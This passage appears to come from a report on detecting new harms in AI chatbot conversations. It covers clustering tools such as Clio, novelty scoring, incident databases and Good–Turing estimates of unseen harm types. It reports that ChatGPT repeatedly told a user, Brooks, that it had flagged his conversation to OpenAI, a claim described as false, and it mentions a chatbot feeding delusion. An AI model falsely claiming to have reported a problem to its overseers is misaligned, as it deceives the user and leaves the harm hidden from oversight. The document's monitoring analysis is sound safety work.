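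Suppose a guard model passes 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 involve a new harm. A reviewer who reads 2,000 messages at random will find about two of the 1,000, and may dismiss them as oddities. Now suppose the messages are sorted by similarity into 500 groups of 2,000, and one group contains half of the 1,000. Reading four messages from each group takes the same effort and also finds about two on average. But if one of those two comes from the group that contains half, about 25 of the next 100 messages the reviewer reads from that group will also involve the harm. Grouping therefore makes a pattern much easier to confirm, although it doesn't make the first discovery more likely.

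### Searching conversation logs and reports

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for finding patterns in conversations without having people read them all. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. They don't need to know in advance what they are looking for, which makes the method suitable for finding harms that nobody has defined.

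The grouping depends on what the summaries describe, though. Brooks's delusion concerned mathematics, so summaries by subject might group his conversations with other people's maths questions. To group cases of dependence, the summaries would have to describe how the chatbot treats the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests using tools like Clio to mark messages for delusion or excessive attachment. Fewer people would then see the raw text, but someone first has to define what counts as delusion or excessive attachment.

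Sangfor adds a novelty score to the grouping. It turns each conversation into a vector and calculates

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

Sangfor keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of its training examples, groups them, and sends any group of at least 30 to its security team. The team decides whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

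The minimum group size saves reviewers' time but delays the discovery of rare harms. If a harm appears ten times a day and half of the cases exceed the novelty threshold, the group takes six days to reach 30 cases, provided the software groups them all together. Mislabelled training data is a bigger weakness, because ten similar conversations marked "safe" in the training set are enough to make a harm look familiar.

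Reports from users and customers don't depend on a novelty score. According to *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), two public collections, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Risk Repository, had indexed more than a thousand AI failures by mid-2025. But somebody has to recognise a failure and know where to report it. People who depend on a chatbot may see no problem. ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged his conversation to OpenAI, so he had reason to think the company already knew about his case. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT's claim was false.

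### Estimating how much is still unseen

Incident reports can also give a rough idea of how many new types are still to come. Suppose reviewers sort 500 incidents by type, and 20 of them are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing rule, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates

chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of incidents. Here it is 20 / 500, or 4%.

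This works because we can treat each incident as if it were the next to arrive and compare it with the other 499. For 20 of the 500 incidents, the type doesn't appear among the others, so 4% would have been new. The next real incident should be of a new type about as often, if it comes from the same source as the others.

An approximate 95% confidence interval is

f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n

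where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 10, the interval runs from about 1.5% to 6.5%.

The estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide the types. If they split fraud into many kinds of scam and 15 more types appear only once, the estimate rises to 7%. The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent and that their sources stay the same, but a news story can bring in dozens of similar reports, and a new product feature can create harms that were impossible before.

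The biggest gap is that reviewers can count only what they recognise as an incident. Suppose they read 10,000 conversations, find 500 incidents and mark the other 9,500 as harmless. If 100 of those 9,500 involve emotional dependence, which nobody on the team regards as a harm, those 100 aren't counted in f₁ or n. The estimate stays at 4%, although the missing type makes up 100 of the 600 real incidents, or 17%.

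Reading more conversations in the same way would not help. The reviewers would see more examples of the types they know, so fewer types would appear only once and the estimate would fall, even as the number of unrecognised cases grew.

It would help more to have people with different expertise reread some of the conversations marked harmless. In this example, clinicians who read 1,000 of the 9,500 would find about ten cases of emotional dependence. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that such cases made up less than about 0.3% of the 9,500, provided they could recognise the harm.
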